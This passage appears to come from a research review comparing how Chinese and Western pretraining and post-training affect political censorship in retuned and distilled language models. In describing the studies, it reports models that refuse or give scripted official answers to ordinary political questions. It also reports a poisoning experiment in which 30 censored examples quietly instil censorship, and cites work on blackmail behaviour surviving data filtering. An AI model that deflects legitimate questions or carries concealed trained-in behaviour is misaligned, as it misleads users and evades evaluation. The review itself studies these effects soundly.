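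This is the most direct evidence here on a Chinese base model with Western tuning. It suggests that the official answers came from Alibaba's post-training, but it is one user's impression, and the write-up gives no scores for Dolphin on the political questions.

### R1 1776 and its accuracy

Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776 in 2025 as an uncensored version of DeepSeek-R1. Perplexity started from R1 itself, which was already post-trained. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and trained R1 on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages.

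They also tested the result independently on 10,030 English questions they had collected that R1 censors. About 90% of the questions came from Reddit and Twitter, and they had removed any that one of three American models flagged as harmful. R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a standard answer praising China in 97.3% of cases, and refused in the rest. R1 1776 neither gave such an answer nor refused on any of the questions.

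However, its answers were not more accurate than the original R1's. Naseh and colleagues found a way to get full answers from the original and had two OpenAI models compare them with R1 1776's on 600 questions. GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58% of cases and o3 in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto. According to GPT-4.1, he had only signed the manifesto, and the original R1 had this right.

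So R1 knew facts about Chinese dissidents that it normally withheld. It probably learned them in pretraining, since a developer has little reason to teach a model about dissidents and then train it not to discuss them. The errors in R1 1776 show that retuning can replace official answers with flattering stories about the other side. A test that only counts censored answers would score those stories as a complete success.

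### Arete and other retuned Qwen models

Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a more recent attempt, in which the American AI company retuned Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to "reinforce Western values". Nous tested the model on 803 questions about subjects such as free expression, surveillance and democracy. For each question, it took two to four facts that an answer should include from a source article. Grok 4.7, from the American company xAI, then checked whether each answer stated these facts and whether it adopted the Chinese state's account.

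| Model | Adopts the official account | Fact score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, original | 22% | 2.32 |
| Arete-27B | 0.9% | 2.98 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16% | 2.39 |
| GLM 5.3 | 15% | 3.10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.5% | 2.58 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0.3% | 3.65 |
| Inkling | 0.3% | 3.96 |

Nous labels the original Qwen "base", but this seems to mean Alibaba's finished release. Nous ran it with its thinking mode off, and a model that has only been pretrained wouldn't normally have such a mode. Arete therefore probably had Chinese post-training before its American tuning.

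According to *Arete-27B* (2026), a summary on a Korean PyTorch forum, the new training used only supervised fine-tuning on about 26 million tokens, repeated once. The example answers came from Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. Waight and colleagues used a similar amount of text in their state-media experiment on Llama 2.

The scores also suggest that a model can get the facts right and still adopt the official account. GLM 5.3 had a slightly higher fact score than Arete but adopted the official account in 15% of its answers. Gemma scored only slightly higher than the original Qwen on facts but almost never adopted that account. The two measures overlap, though, because an answer that denies a single required fact gets a fact score of zero. Some of Arete's improvement on facts may therefore reflect the same change in framing that the other measure already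 counts.

The test is weak evidence for the claim about Western values. It penalises a model for giving the Chinese government's account but not for giving an American one, and a model could avoid that penalty without holding any particular values. Running Bladon and Bent's country disputes on both versions would show whether Arete only stopped repeating official language or also stopped favouring China.

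Nous has an interest in the result because it wrote both the training data and the test. It removed training questions that overlapped with the test, and it has published the weights, questions and scoring scripts so others can check the figures. The training and test questions were all in English, although several Chinese models are most biased in Chinese.

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, compares similar reductions reported by two other companies. Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. An unnamed model judged that 98 of the 113 answers to sensitive questions (86.7%) were censored, compared with four (3.5%) for Interpretic's modified version. Hirundo started from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, a post-trained model for programming, and reports a fall from 46.6%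 to 4.0% on its own 500 questions.

Both companies publish the modified models they tested, but no independent replication had been found by 1 November 2026. The baseline figures depend heavily on the test. Interpretic found censorship in 87% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers, while Nous found the official account in 22% of the same model's answers. The two tests used different languages, questions and definitions.

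Hirundo's results on code are more surprising. When the client in the system prompt was an American defence contractor, attackers could exploit 70% of the web apps Qwen3-Coder wrote, compared with 59% for a Chinese contractor. After Hirundo's changes, this gap was no longer statistically significant. If that holds up, a model's political leanings may be connected to its behaviour on non-political tasks. But Hirundo chose the programming task, out of 11, that had shown the clearest gap, and the modified model still had a significant gap between the American contractor and a neutral client.

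### Llama models trained on DeepSeek's answers

DeepSeek made two models with the opposite combination, a Western base and Chinese post-training, by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on outputs from its own R1 model. They were among six smaller models that DeepSeek trained with about 800,000 examples; the other four were based on Qwen. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B started from the base version of Llama 3.1. The 70B version started from Llama 3.3, which Meta released only as a post-trained model.

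Naseh and colleagues gave the 10,030 questions that R1 censors to all six models distilled from it. The 8B Llama model censored 0.25% of them (about 25 questions) and the 70B Llama model 0.15% (about 15). The Qwen-based models censored between 0.26% and 0.30%. Most of the censored questions were about Tiananmen Square. The researchers think the training data may have included a few censored answers.

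One developer tuned base models from both countries on outputs from the same teacher, and the results hardly differed. This is some evidence that the base makes little difference to censorship, but all the rates are so close to zero that the test could easily have missed a difference. The questions were also chosen based on R1's behavior. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba tuned itself, clearly refused only 13 of them, although Alibaba's models use a good deal of official language in other tests.

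Despite the low rates, censorship can spread through training on a model's answers. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them all. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%) and became more likely to censor other sensitive subjects. Its maths and science scores barely changed, so ordinary capability tests wouldn't have revealed the censorship. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through Alibaba's post-training, which may have made the censorship easier to instil than it would be in a Llama base model.

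Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found that DeepSeek's 70B Llama model often refuses to discuss Taiwan, human rights, China's political system and other subjects sensitive for the Chinese government. They searched for refused topics automatically, counting a topic if at least half of the test requests failed. The search found none of these refusals in Llama 3.3, the model DeepSeek built on, so they presumably came from DeepSeek's training examples.

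A search for refusals can find them even when they are rare, which could explain part of the disagreement with Naseh and colleagues. It can't explain all of it, because Rager and colleagues found that the model skipped its reasoning in nearly every refusal, while Naseh and colleagues saw no censored answers of that form from the same model. The two teams may have formatted their prompts differently or used different settings. Running both sets of questions on one copy of the model, with Llama 3.3 as a control, would help explain the remaining difference.

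### Refusals that returned after retuning

Perplexity also retuned DeepSeek's 70B Llama model, as R1-1776-70B, which Rager and colleagues tested. At full precision, it refused none of the politically sensitive topics. An 8-bit version, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, refused ten groups of them. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the 8-bit version began with "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question", as DeepSeek's R1 does.

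Rounding the weights can't teach a model to refuse questions about Tiananmen, so Perplexity's retuning must have suppressed the tendency without removing it. Since this model has an American base and Llama 3.3 showed no such refusals, the tendency probably came from DeepSeek's post-training examples rather than pretraining. Developers who find official answers in a retuned Chinese chat model therefore can't assume the answers come from its pretraining text.

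The problem also affected users. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's service had been running the compressed version, while its developers had evaluated the full one. Perplexity fixed this by 8 April 2025. Running the same check on compressed copies of Arete would show whether compression raises its low rate as well.

### An American model trained on Chinese finance answers

More recent evidence comes from *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (2026). Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla of CTGT, a company that sells AI to the finance industry, trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash. GPT-OSS had already been post-trained, so this training was added on top of its American tuning.

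They tested for censorship with pairs of similar questions, one about China and one about another country. For example, they paired the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four American models scored each answer from 0 to 100 for censorship. The difference in scores within a pair shows whether a model avoids China's difficult subjects in particular or difficult subjects in general.

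On 76 pairs about politics, DeepSeek's answers about China scored 45 points higher for censorship than its answers about other countries. The gap was 0.4 points for the original GPT-OSS and −1.4 for the version trained on DeepSeek's answers, and the difference between those two gaps was not statistically significant. CTGT benefits commercially from showing that such models are safe to use, but it has published the questions, answers and scoring code.

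The result is plausible for a narrow task like finance, but it doesn't show what would happen if a Western developer trained a model on a Chinese model's answers to everyday questions. Those answers would include more politics and more of the Chinese model's usual manner.

Removing political answers from such data might not be enough, either. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind studied how traits pass from one model to another through example answers. For two traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, they found small sets of prompts whose removal from the training data didn't remove the trait, although having a different model answer them did. Liu, Xu and colleagues similarly found that political leanings could pass through answers about arithmetic. CTGT's result is therefore good evidence about one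 teacher, one student and one subject, but it doesn't rule out the same effect with other models or subjects.

### How well the table is filled

The two mixed cells contain few clean cases. Dolphin clearly has a Chinese base and no Chinese post-training, but this evidence includes no published scores for its political answers. R1 1776, Arete and the models from Interpretic and Hirundo all started from Chinese models that had already been post-trained. Among Western models tuned on Chinese outputs, DeepSeek's 8B Llama model is the cleanest case because it started from a base model. However, its training examples concentrated on reasoning, whereas a typical Chinese chat model also learns from examples chosen to meet political requirements.

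All these studies measure censorship or official language. None covers the broader moral values on which Chinese and Western models seem to agree, or the disputes between countries in which Qwen's post-training made such a difference.

Nous has published its training data, which would make a better experiment fairly cheap to run. Researchers could have both Inkling and a Chinese chat model answer the same prompts, then fine-tune a Qwen base model and a Llama base model separately on each set of answers. The four resulting models would cover every combination of base model and answer source, with the same prompts and training method. The Qwen base might still have seen some assistant data in pretraining, but none of the four would start from a model that another developer had already fully post-trained.
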